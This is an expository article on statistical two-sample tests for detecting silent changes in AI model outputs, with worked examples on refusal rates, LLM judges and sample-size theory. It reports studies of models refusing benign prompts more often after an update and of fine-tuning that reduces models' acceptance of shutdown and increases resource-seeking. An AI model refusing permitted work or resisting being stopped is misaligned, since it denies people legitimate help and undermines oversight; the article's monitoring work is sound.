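# Two-Sample Tests for Discrete Distributions and Shifts in AI Model Outputs

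## Comparing two batches of model outputs: the statistical problem

A two-sample test is a procedure for deciding whether two sets of observations could have come from the same probability distribution. If the observations are discrete, meaning each falls into a category such as "yes", "no" or a particular word, the test uses the number of times each category appears in each set. Such tests have long been used on text. *Testing High-dimensional Multinomials with Applications to Text Analysis* (Cai, Ke and Turner, 2023) mentions the Federalist Papers, which three authors published under one pseudonym. Statisticians later tried to work out who wrote each paper by comparing word frequencies.

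The same question arises about language models. A company that builds on one usually reaches it through an API, which accepts prompts and returns text, and cannot see the system behind it. The provider may retrain the model, store its numbers at lower precision to save money, or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) also lists unintended causes of change, such as a different compiler or a request that goes to the wrong server.

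Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had a problem of that last kind in the summer of 2025. According to McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), which Anthropic published that September, a routing error began on August 5 to send some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a version that could read much longer inputs. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. By then there were two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes excluded the most probable next word.

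Chauvin and colleagues point out that the faults went undetected for weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the trouble looked at first like normal variation in performance. Some variation is expected, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. McAllister explains that Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed user reports with helping the company isolate the bugs.

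Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a later round of complaints to three further changes. Other providers' models change too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model) over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. When asked, one provider, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

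### From responses to a table of counts

A batch is the set of responses collected over one period or from one version of a model, and the earlier of two batches is the reference batch. Both batches should be responses to the same prompts, or to prompts from the same source; otherwise a change in what people ask will look like a change in what the model answers. The usual remedy is a probe set, a fixed list of prompts that the monitor sends repeatedly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) audit APIs this way in *Model Equality Testing*, with a reference batch that can come from the same API at an earlier date or from the published weights of an open model.

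Next the monitor has to decide which replies count as the same answer. Suppose a probe is a question about how to open a neighbour's front door without a key, and the model replies, "I can't help with opening a lock that isn't yours." The monitor can categorise this reply at several levels of detail.

| Level | Category of this reply | Number of possible categories |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or not | refusal | 2 |
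| First token | "I" | 128,256 (Llama 3) |
| Exact text | the whole sentence | about 10¹²⁷⁷ (Llama 3, 250 tokens) |

A token is a word or piece of a word from the model's fixed vocabulary. Gao and colleagues give a vocabulary size of 128,256 for Llama 3, Meta's open model, and mention 250 tokens as a common length for longer answers. The last figure in the table, 128,256 to the power of 250, is the number of possible answers of that length to a single prompt. In practice a model gives appreciable probability to only a few tokens at each position, so the number of texts it might plausibly write is much smaller, but still far larger than any batch a monitor could collect.

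The choice of level determines which changes a test can detect. If the model changes the wording of its refusals to "Sorry, I can't help with that", the first token and the exact text change but the refusal label does not. Merging categories can hide a difference but never create one. An ordinary benchmark sorts answers into only two categories, right and wrong, so it doesn't record whether a model made a mistake and corrected it before reaching the right answer. Categorizing responses by their exact text hides no differences, but Gao and colleagues warn that a small sample may contain no duplicates, in which case every category holds a single response.

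Whatever the level, the result is a count table with one row per batch. Here is one for first tokens, with 100 responses in each batch:

| | "I" | "Sorry" | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference batch | 52 | 29 | 19 | 100 |
| New batch | 31 | 49 | 20 | 100 |

Each row comes from an unobserved list of probabilities. Let p = (p₁, …, pₖ) be the list for the reference batch and q = (q₁, …, qₖ) the list for the new one, where k is the number of categories. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test is designed to refute, is that p = q. Plunkett and Park (2017) state the problem this way in *Two-Sample Test for Sparse High Dimensional Multinomial Distributions*. Running the test does not require knowing p.

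The multinomial distribution links the hidden list to the visible row. It gives the probability of each possible row of counts when n responses fall independently into k categories:

P(x₁, …, xₖ) = n! / (x₁! × … × xₖ!) × p₁^x₁ × … × pₖ^xₖ

If the model opens with "I" 50% of the time, with "Sorry" 30% of the time and with something else 20% of the time, then four responses will split 2, 1 and 1 with probability 12 × 0.5² × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.18. The 12 is the number of orders in which that split can occur. Even the more likely rows have low probabilities, so two rows from an unchanged model will seldom match exactly.

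### How far apart two lists are

Comparing two distributions requires a measure of how much they differ. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and the total variation distance is half of that. Let p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), so that "I" and "Sorry" swap probabilities. The differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0, so the L1 distance is 0.4 and the total variation distance is 0.2. Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, prefer total variation because it has a plain meaning, namely the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. In this example, the event "the response begins with 'Sorry'" has the largest gap, with its probability rising from 0.3 to 0.5.

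Given that meaning, the share of misrouted requests limited how visible the Anthropic routing fault could have been. Suppose a share w of requests goes to a faulty server whose responses follow some other list r. The batch as a whole then follows q = (1 − w)p + wr, and the total variation distance between q and p is w times the distance between r and p. Since no distance exceeds 1, the distance between q and p is at most w. For Sonnet 4, this upper bound was 0.16 in the worst hour and 0.008 in early August. The true distances were presumably far smaller, since a version of Claude still answered the misrouted requests. McAllister puts the peak share on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock at 0.18%, so the bound for probes sent through Bedrock would have been 0.0018.

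Many of the tests for long lists of categories use the squared Euclidean distance instead, which is the sum of the squared differences. In the example it is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. This distance is useful because one can estimate it by counting matching pairs, meaning pairs of responses in the same category. Two responses from the reference distribution match with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and so do two from the new distribution. One response from each matches with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34. The squared distance is the sum of the two within-batch probabilities minus twice the across-batch probability, which is 0.38 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.08. If the model has changed, pairs from the same batch therefore match more often than pairs from different batches.

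Two changes can have the same total variation but very different squared Euclidean distances. If 1,000 categories each have probability 0.001, and half rise to 0.0014 while the other half fall to 0.0006, the total variation is 0.2, as in the three-category example. The squared Euclidean distance is 0.00016, which is 500 times smaller than in that example, because the change is spread over many more categories.

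The total variation distance between the observed frequencies of two batches can be large even when the model has not changed. Two batches of long answers from the same model may have no exact text in common, and the observed distance is then 1, the maximum. A test for change therefore has to compare the observed distance with the distances that chance alone would produce.

### Deciding when a difference is too large for chance

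A p-value provides that comparison by giving the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. The permutation test finds it without a formula for p.

Suppose the reference batch has five responses and no refusals, and the new batch has five responses, four of which are refusals. Pooled without their batch labels, the ten responses can be split into two batches of five in 252 ways. All four refusals land in the new batch in 6 of these splits and in the reference batch in another 6. No other split gives so large a gap, so the p-value is 12/252, or about 0.048. If the new batch had three refusals instead, the p-value would be 42/252, or about 0.17.

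The argument works because, if the model has not changed and the responses are independent draws, each of the 252 deals was equally likely to be the real one. The number of deals grows rapidly with batch size, so for bigger batches a computer reshuffles the labels at random, perhaps a thousand times, and recomputes the statistic each time. Gao and colleagues also describe an alternative, drawing fresh pairs of batches from the reference model and measuring how much they differ. The permutation test doesn't need these extra responses, but it may be less sensitive.

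A monitor sets a limit in advance, often 0.05, and reports a change if the p-value is at or below it. This rule has two error rates. The first, the false-alarm rate (type I error), is the probability of reporting a change when there is none. Balakrishnan and Wasserman require this rate to stay within its limit for every list of probabilities that the two batches might share, since nobody knows the true one. For batches of five, the worst case is a model that refuses exactly half the time, and the rule then gives a false alarm in 2.1% of comparisons. The rate is below 5% because so few different tables are possible that the p-value moves past the limit in large steps.

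Power is the probability of detecting a change of a given size when it has happened. If the refusal rate rises from 10% to 70%, which any user would notice, the same rule detects the change 37% of the time. Failing to detect a change in small batches is therefore very weak evidence that the model has stayed the same.

A test's power depends on the size of the change, and because q can be arbitrarily close to p, no test can reliably detect every difference. Theorists therefore often study closeness tests, which must distinguish the case where p and q are equal from the case where they are at least a distance ε apart. Either answer is acceptable in between. There is a precise answer to how large the batches must be, given ε and the number of categories, and it comes after the simpler case of short lists.

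### What the set-up takes for granted

All of this rests on two assumptions. The first is that the responses in a batch are independent draws from a single distribution. Chauvin and colleagues explicitly assume independence to keep the analysis tractable. The assumption fits the Anthropic incident poorly, because the faulty routing was "sticky", in McAllister's word. A user whose request had once gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so bad responses came in clusters.

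The other assumption is that the list of categories was fixed before anyone looked at the responses. Refusal labels and token vocabularies easily meet this assumption. Free text has no ready-made categories, so analysts may be tempted to define them after noticing something odd. After the incident, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Unexpected characters are a sound category for testing later batches, but using them to test the batch where they were first noticed would not have been fair.

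### Two meanings of "sparse"

The statistical literature uses the word "sparse" in two senses. Sparse counts, the case Plunkett and Park consider, occur when a table has many categories and most hold only 0, 1 or 2 observations. The classical chi-square test is then unreliable because it relies on large counts in each cell. The word can also describe a change in the model that affects only a few of its many probabilities.

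Sparse counts and sparse changes can occur separately. With 500 responses per batch, the 1,000-category example above has an expected count of 0.5 in every cell before the change and 0.7 or 0.3 after it, so the counts are sparse but the change affects every category. With 10,000 responses over 20 topic labels, the average count is 500 per label, and if a few percentage points have only moved from one label to another, the change is sparse but the counts are not. A model that begins to open with "Sorry" where it used to open with "I" produces both kinds of sparsity in a table of first tokens, because only two of the 128,256 categories have changed probability and nearly all the rest are empty.

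The distinction affects the choice of test. Cai and colleagues propose a statistic that pools evidence over the whole vocabulary. They acknowledge that it has less power than methods built for sparse changes when the number of affected words is far below the square root of the vocabulary size (about 358 for Llama 3). The distinction doesn't matter when there are only two categories, such as refusals and everything else, because any rise in one is an equal fall in the other.

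## Refusal rates and other short lists of labels

Changes are easiest to detect when a monitor sorts responses into a handful of labels and each label has hundreds of responses. Suppose a model's refusal rate rose from 3.0% in the reference batch (300 of 10,000 prompts) to 3.6% in the new one (360 of 10,000). If the responses are independent and the mix of prompts hasn't changed, a few textbook formulas are enough to decide whether chance could explain the rise.

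### Comparing two rates

The two-proportion z test divides the difference between the rates by its standard error, which is the typical size of the difference that chance alone produces:

z = (q − p) / √( r(1 − r)(1/n + 1/m) )

Here p and q are the observed refusal rates, n and m are the batch sizes, and r is the refusal rate in the two batches combined, 3.3%. The standard error is about 0.25 percentage points, so z is about 2.4. If the model hasn't changed and the batches are large, z is above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time. The p-value here is about 0.018, so the monitor reports a change.

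It could easily have missed this one. If the true rates are 3.0% and 3.6%, batches of 10,000 give a significant result only 66% of the time. The number of responses needed in each batch for 80% power is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5% and 0.84 to power of 80%. For a rise from 3.0% to 3.6%, n is about 13,900. For a rise to 4.0% it is about 5,300. The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving the change roughly quadruples the batch.

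By this arithmetic, faults that affect few requests take very large batches to detect. Suppose the wrong servers in Anthropic's routing incident had refused 10% of prompts instead of 3% (an invented figure, since the real fault wasn't about refusals). With 0.8% of requests misrouted, as in early August, the overall refusal rate would have risen to 3.06%, and a monitor would have needed about 1.5 million responses per batch to detect the change. With 16% misrouted, as in the worst hour, the rate would have risen to 4.1%, and about 4,300 responses per batch would have been enough.

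### More than two labels

Pearson's chi-square test handles longer lists. It compares each count in the table with the count expected if both batches shared the same probabilities, and adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all the cells. For two batches of equal size, with counts xᵢ and yᵢ for label i, this simplifies to

χ² = Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / (xᵢ + yᵢ)

For the earlier table of first tokens (52, 29 and 19 responses against 31, 49 and 20), the three terms are 5.31, 5.13 and 0.03, so χ² is about 10.5. With k labels, we compare χ² with a chi-square distribution on k − 1 degrees of freedom. For three labels, that distribution exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time, and the p-value here is 0.005. The two large terms are for "I" and "Sorry", so the change is in those tokens. With two labels, χ² is the square of z, and the chi-square test is identical to the z-test.

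Adding labels that show no further difference between the batches makes the test weaker. Suppose the monitor in the refusal example also divides the answers into long and short, half and half in each batch. χ² is still 5.64, but the table now has three labels, and the p-value rises from 0.018 to 0.060. Someone who mainly cares about refusals should therefore test refusals on their own, and decide to do so before looking at the counts.

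By the usual rule of thumb, the chi-square distribution is reliable when every cell has an expected count of at least five. Even a large batch can fail this condition. Suppose no English answer in a reference batch of 10,000 contains Thai characters, but six of 10,000 do in the new batch. The expected count of such answers is then only three per batch. The chi-square p-value is 0.014. The permutation test gives the correct value, 0.031, which is the probability (2/64) that all six land in the same batch by chance. For a table with two labels, statisticians call the permutation test Fisher's exact test.

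In very large batches, it hardly matters which formula measures the difference. Grootveld, Chen and Gandikota (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Tests for One- and Two-Sample Problems*, study a test based on relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a fixed list of labels, the test's probability of missing a change shrinks roughly as e^(−nB), where n is the size of each batch and B = −2 ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ). No test can improve on this rate without almost always raising a false alarm for some unchanged model. Harsha, Ravi and Koch (2026), in *Second-Order Asymptotics of Two-Sample Tests*, show that a large class of formulas, including Pearson's, shares both this rate and the next correction to it, which depends on the number of labels.

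These theorems are a poor guide to batch size when the change is small. In the refusal example, B is 0.00028, which suggests a miss rate of about 6% with 10,000 responses per batch, but the actual rate is 34%.

### Sending the same prompts to both versions

The calculations so far treat the batches as unrelated. A monitor that sends the same 10,000 prompts to both versions also learns which prompts changed label:

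| | New version refuses | New version answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Old version answers | 90 | 9,610 | 9,700 |
| Total | 360 | 9,640 | 10,000 |

The refusal rates are still 3.0% and 3.6%. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 120 prompts whose label flipped. If both versions refuse equally often, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. With b new refusals and c lost ones,

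z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (90 − 30) / √120 ≈ 5.5

When there are few flips, the binomial distribution gives an exact p-value.

The same net rise of 60 refusals gave z = 2.4 before. z is higher here only because most prompts get the same label both times. If the two versions refused unrelated sets of prompts, about 349 refusals would be new and 289 would disappear, and z would drop back to 60/√638 ≈ 2.4. When the label flips on only 1.2% of prompts, 80% power takes about 2,600 prompts sent to both versions, compared with 13,900 separate responses from each. A model that samples its answers at random will flip some labels even without an update, which adds noise but favours neither direction.

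Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply this test to models that have been compressed or otherwise sped up. They ran several open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total and marked each answer right or wrong. They used a one-sided exact version of McNemar's test because they were looking only for drops in accuracy. Some of the modifications should in theory change nothing, while others store numbers at lower precision. In one case these numbers include the "KV cache", which holds the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens.

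| Change to Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy change (points) | Questions that flipped | p-value, all benchmarks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same command, run again) | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Different hardware | +0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| 8-bit model | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| 8-bit KV cache | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

An identical rerun flipped 1.3% of the questions even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness, because rounding errors accumulate differently from run to run. The 8-bit model and the 8-bit KV cache flipped nearly the same share of questions, but only the KV cache made the model worse, so a count of flips that ignores their direction is a poor way to detect a decline. The 0.79-point drop is a little over 4 standard errors in a paired test, which counts flips, but only about 1.8 if one treats the two runs as independent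 samples.

Kübler and colleagues slightly overstate their headline result, that they can attribute a drop of just 0.3% to real degradation. That drop, on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, has a pooled p-value of 0.025. But they also combined the benchmarks in two other ways, and counted a model as degraded if any of the three p-values was below 0.05. A standard correction for three tests would raise 0.025 to 0.075, above that threshold.

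Matched prompts have also revealed a change in refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) put the same 141 biology prompts to Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, five times each. Going by the majority of the five answers, versions 4.5 and 4.6 agreed on every prompt. Version 4.7 refused every prompt that 4.6 had refused, plus 23 that 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all 23 would go the same way about once in four million times. *RefusalBench* also reports a test on individual answers, 112 of which flipped, but the count of 23 prompts is safer to use because five answers to one prompt aren't five independent pieces of evidence.

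### Mistakes in the labels

Someone or something has to decide whether each response is a refusal, and for thousands of responses it is usually a list of key phrases or another language model acting as a judge. Two numbers describe how well it does. The sensitivity s is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals, and the specificity c is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the true rate and the rate that the judge reports:

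reported rate = (s + c − 1) × true rate + (1 − c)

If s and c stay the same, the final term is the same for both batches and cancels out of the difference between their rates. The factor s + c − 1 remains and shrinks every true difference. It is zero for a judge that guesses at random.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) measured both numbers on 200 responses that people had labelled, 94 of them refusals. A list of 31 phrases such as "I cannot" missed 41 of the refusals, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. A language model trained as a judge, from the SORRY-Bench project, missed only 7 but labelled 13 of the other 106 responses as refusals. Applied to a true rise from 3.0% to 3.6%, those error rates give:

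| Labels | Sensitivity | Specificity | Factor | Reported rise | Responses per batch for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 1 | 3.0% to 3.6% | 13,900 |
| Key phrases | 56.4% | 96.2% | 0.53 | 5.4% to 5.7% | 82,000 |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 92.6% | 87.7% | 0.80 | 14.7% to 15.2% | 86,000 |

The trained judge is much more accurate overall but no better for this purpose. When refusals are rare, nearly all responses are non-refusals, so mislabelling even a small share of them as refusals obscures the real ones. Specificity is therefore the first property to check in a judge used to monitor rare behaviour.

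The exact figures will differ on other material. On a different set of responses, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that phrase matching agreed with people 90.0% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the 200 responses above.

Lee and colleagues recommend solving the equation for the true rate when s and c are known. This corrects the estimate but adds no power, because it enlarges the difference and its standard error by the same factor. Estimating s and c also takes a lot of hand-labelling. In one of their examples, it takes about 200 labelled responses to narrow the confidence interval to less than 10 percentage points, and an interval near that width is still far too wide to detect a change of 0.6 points.

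An imperfect judge that stays the same can't make an unchanged model look changed, since it makes the same mistakes on both batches on average. But its error rate can change when the model's style changes. Suppose true refusals rise from 3.0% to 3.6%, but the new version declines more indirectly, so the phrase list catches 40% of refusals instead of 56.4%. The reported rate then falls from 5.4% to 5.1%.

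Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem in real data when language models graded two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the factor s + c − 1 was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. When Fiedler corrected both scores with a single set of error rates, one comparison put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Anyone monitoring a model should therefore check the judge's grades by hand on responses from both versions.

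The judge can change too. It is often a model behind an API, and *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that a silent update to it looks like a change in the product. If the judge's specificity falls from 96.2% to 95.6%, the reported refusal rate of an unchanged model rises by almost 0.6 points, as much as the whole effect in the running example. The remedy in *Who Drifted* is an anchor set, a collection of human-labeled responses that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Those responses never change, so any drift in their scores must come from the judge. If the old responses are still on file, a monitor can also use one version of the judge to label both batches.

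### ChatGPT in 2023 and 2025

In the best-known comparison of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers labelled by hand every response to a set of 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer. The number GPT-4 answered fell from 21 in March to 5 in June, while the number GPT-3.5 answered rose from 2 to 8.

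The GPT-4 change is statistically significant even if one ignores the pairing (z = 3.4). Chen and colleagues' claim that GPT-3.5 became less conservative is doubtful, because Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.10. McNemar's test would give a p-value between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on how many of the two questions answered in March were among the eight answered in June.

Labelling by hand was wise because GPT-4's refusals also changed in form, from a paragraph of explanation to a one-line apology, and such a change can make a phrase list miscount refusals. Their coding test shows how much a result can depend on how a label is defined. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. After they stripped the extra text, the share that passed the tests rose between versions, from 52% to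 70%.

They also measured, on at least one task, how often answers differ between two runs of the same model version. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June 27% of the time. Two runs of the March version differed 2.8% of the time, and two runs of the June version differed 7.0% of the time, so randomness explains only a small part of the difference between versions.

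Two years later, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a larger reversal even though the model's name had not changed. They tested how ChatGPT responds to signs of delusional thinking in 20-turn conversations, with another model playing the user. An existing benchmark had run the same 14 opening prompts on ChatGPT-5 through the API in August 2025, and bad behaviours, such as flattery or endorsing a delusion, outnumbered good ones, such as pushing back, by roughly ten to one. In October, good behaviours outnumbered bad ones by about the same ratio.

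OpenAI had named the API model "gpt-5-chat-latest", so users could expect updates, but they couldn't tell from the name whether one had happened. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and the 20 turns within each are far from independent. GPT-5 did the grading, so the judge may have changed too. But the older ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in August and October, and a change in the judge or the test set-up should have shifted both models' scores.

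### How small a shift a set of probes can detect

Kaplan (2026) points out that neither of these studies stated how small a change it could have detected. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan treats a probe set like a laboratory scale, first checking that it reads zero when nothing has changed and then testing it on changes of known size.

Kaplan used three groups of probes to test two small open models: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason at length before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't. The first group had 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, about whether the model would turn down resources or influence that its task didn't require. The second had 30 questions about whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and the third had 35 harmful requests. A separate language model sorted each reply into a few categories,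 one of which counted as "aligned". For harmful requests, the aligned category was refusal.

To provide a baseline with no change in the model, every version of each model answered every probe twice. On the questions about resources, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

For the known weights, Kaplan fine-tuned (further trained) the models on 6,000 medical questions with a chosen share of subtly harmful answers. Kaplan always compared them with a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, since any fine-tuning can change behaviour.

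The smallest shift that the probes would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, where 2.8 is the same 1.96 + 0.84 as in the batch-size formula. For the questions about resources, this was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. It was smaller for Qwen with reasoning on because that model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, and a rate so close to 100% varies little. For the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points. Many published misalignment rates are below 1%, and Kaplan calculates that telling 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies per model.

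The harmful training had very different effects depending on whether Qwen reasoned before it answered. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often each model gave the aligned answer about resources:

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
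| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers was within 3 points of the one trained on correct answers. A monitor could reasonably have concluded that nothing important had changed. Switching off reasoning in the same model revealed a 30-point shift. Measurements of the model's internal activity had also moved steadily with the share of harmful answers in the training data.

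Part of the explanation may be that reasoning pushes every version towards 100% aligned, leaving little room for differences, but that can't account for 30 points. Kaplan also suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mostly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning lets its original safety training take effect again. In a separate run at 75% harmful, just 256 tokens of reasoning cut the shift from 21 points to 5. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a probe set should cover answers with and without reasoning.

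If a judge treats both versions alike, the constant term in the equation above cancels but the shrinkage remains, so Kaplan's argument that the judge's biases cancel is only partly right. When Kaplan checked the labels on medical advice, the judge had labelled only 77% of known harmful answers as harmful. With reasoning off, it labelled 54% of the fully harmful Qwen's medical answers as harmful. If it missed the same share of harmful answers in that test, the true figure is about 70%.

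Repeated scoring of the same probe replies showed that the judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the random variation. Most of the rest came from the models, so more questions would improve precision much more than a better judge. Kaplan tested only deliberate changes to two small models, with one training run for most of the harmful shares. Even the unmodified Qwen's results varied by up to 3 points between servers, about as much as the smallest shift the probes could detect with reasoning on.

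## How large the batches must be when there are many categories

The tests for short lists work well because each category has plenty of responses. A table of Llama 3's first tokens has 128,256 categories, so a batch of 10,000 responses leaves most of them empty. A monitor can still detect a change by counting pairs of responses with the same first token, since some pairs match even when most categories are empty.

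Theorists study how many responses this takes using closeness tests, which must distinguish equal distributions from ones at least ε apart in L1 distance. Here n is the number of responses in each batch and k is the number of categories. The test is usually required to be right at least two times in three in either case. That standard is lenient, but meeting a stricter one takes fairly few additional responses.

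### Why it is wasteful to estimate both distributions

The obvious approach is to estimate p and q separately and then compare the estimates. This requires a number of responses proportional to k/ε², according to *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Valiant and colleagues, 2013). With k = 128,256 first tokens and an L1 distance of ε = 0.1 (a total variation distance of 0.05), k/ε² is about 12.8 million.

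*Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Batu, Fortnow and colleagues, 2010) explains why estimating a distribution takes so many samples. Suppose a model chooses at random from half of a list of a million answers, and an observer doesn't know which half. After 10,000 responses, the observer has seen at most 10,000 of the answers in use and can only guess at the remaining 490,000 or more, so any estimate of the whole distribution will be badly wrong.

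A test can detect a change without a list of the answers the model uses. Two batches of 10,000 from this model will have about 200 matching pairs between them. If the new version had switched to the other half of the list, a batch from the old version and a batch from the new one would have none. The change is obvious even though each batch covers only 2% of the answers in use.

### Counting matching pairs

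Batu and colleagues, who presented an early version of their work in 2000, built the first closeness test whose batch size grows more slowly than k. The test uses matching pairs to estimate the squared Euclidean distance.

Common categories produce so many matches that the random variation in their number obscures differences between the distributions. So Batu and colleagues compared the frequencies of common categories directly and counted matches only among the rest. The batch size for their test grows as k^(2/3) log k / ε^(8/3), which is still large for small changes. With 128,256 categories and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 14 million, which is no better than estimating both distributions.

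Chan and colleagues replaced the two steps with a single statistic. If a category has X responses in the reference batch and Y in the new one, then

Z = Σ ((X − Y)² − X − Y) / (X + Y)

where the sum covers every category that appears at least once. The numerator is twice the number of matching pairs within batches minus twice the number across them. Some examples:

| Responses in the category (reference, new) | Contribution to Z |
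|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | +1 |
| 1, 1 | −1 |
| 3, 0 | +2 |
| 2, 1 | −0.67 |
| 60, 40 | +3 |

A category seen once adds nothing to Z, because a single response can't match anything. A category seen twice adds 1 if both responses are in the same batch and subtracts 1 if they are in different batches. When the model hasn't changed, these two outcomes are equally likely, so they cancel on average. Categories seen more often also contribute zero on average. When the model has changed, Z tends to be positive.

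Dividing by X + Y keeps common categories from dominating the variance. With the division, a category with 100 responses contributes about as much variance as two categories seen twice, instead of as much as nearly 5,000 such categories without it.

The best rate doesn't require a direct approach like this, although Chan and colleagues thought that a test that handled common and rare categories separately couldn't reach it. Diakonikolas and Kane (2016), in *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions*, found that the wasteful part was estimating the common categories, and they split those categories up instead. If "I" appears 50 times in a set of responses reserved for this step, they replace it with 51 artificial categories and assign each "I" in the remaining responses to one of them at random. This leaves the L1 distance unchanged, but no category is very common any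 more, so counting matches is enough to achieve the best rate.

Z is also closely related to a much older formula. For batches of equal size, it is Pearson's chi-square minus the number of categories that appear in either batch. Reshuffling the batch labels doesn't alter that number, so a permutation test gives exactly the same p-value for Z as for chi-square. A monitor with a sparse table can therefore keep the chi-square formula, provided the p-value comes from reshuffling and not from the chi-square distribution. (Some other statistics approximately follow a normal distribution even in sparse tables, which avoids the reshuffling.)

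### The rate

Chan and colleagues prove that if the L1 distance is ε, Z averages at least n²ε²/(4k + 2n). If nothing has changed, Z has average zero and variance at most 2n or 2k, whichever is smaller. The batches are large enough for a test to work once the average after a change is well above the square root of that variance.

Suppose the batch is smaller than the list of categories. Ignoring constants, the average is n²ε²/k and the random variation is √n, so n has to reach k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3). If the batch is larger than the list, the average is nε² and the random variation is √k, so n has to reach √k/ε². (Chan and colleagues set the threshold for reporting a change at a multiple of √n, which suits sparse tables. For batches larger than the list, their variance bound calls for a multiple of √k.)

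Overall, the batch size grows as the larger of the two:

n ∝ max( k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √k/ε² )

The two expressions are equal when k = ε^(−4), which is 16 categories for ε = 0.5 and 10,000 for ε = 0.1. On longer lists the k^(2/3) term is larger, and on shorter ones the √k term is. The table compares this rate with the cost of estimating both distributions:

| Categories (k) | Testing, ε = 0.1 | Larger term | Estimating, ε = 0.1 | Testing, ε = 0.5 | Larger term | Estimating, ε = 0.5 |
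|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141 | √k | 200 | 6 | √k | 8 |
| 1,000 | 3,160 | √k | 100,000 | 252 | k^(2/3) | 4,000 |
| 128,256 | 54,800 | k^(2/3) | 12.8 million | 6,410 | k^(2/3) | 513,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 215,000 | k^(2/3) | 100 million | 25,200 | k^(2/3) | 4 million |

The figures in the table are growth rates with the constants left out. For two categories, the formula for comparing refusal rates gives a batch size of about 1,560 responses to detect a shift from 50% to 55% (an L1 distance of 0.1) with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. This is 11 times the figure in the table. For 1,000 equally likely categories, half of which become 40% more likely and half 40% less likely, the growth rate gives 339, but Z needs about 1,500 responses per batch for the same power. The missing factor depends on the distributions as well as the error rates, so the table is better for comparing cases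 than for choosing a batch size.

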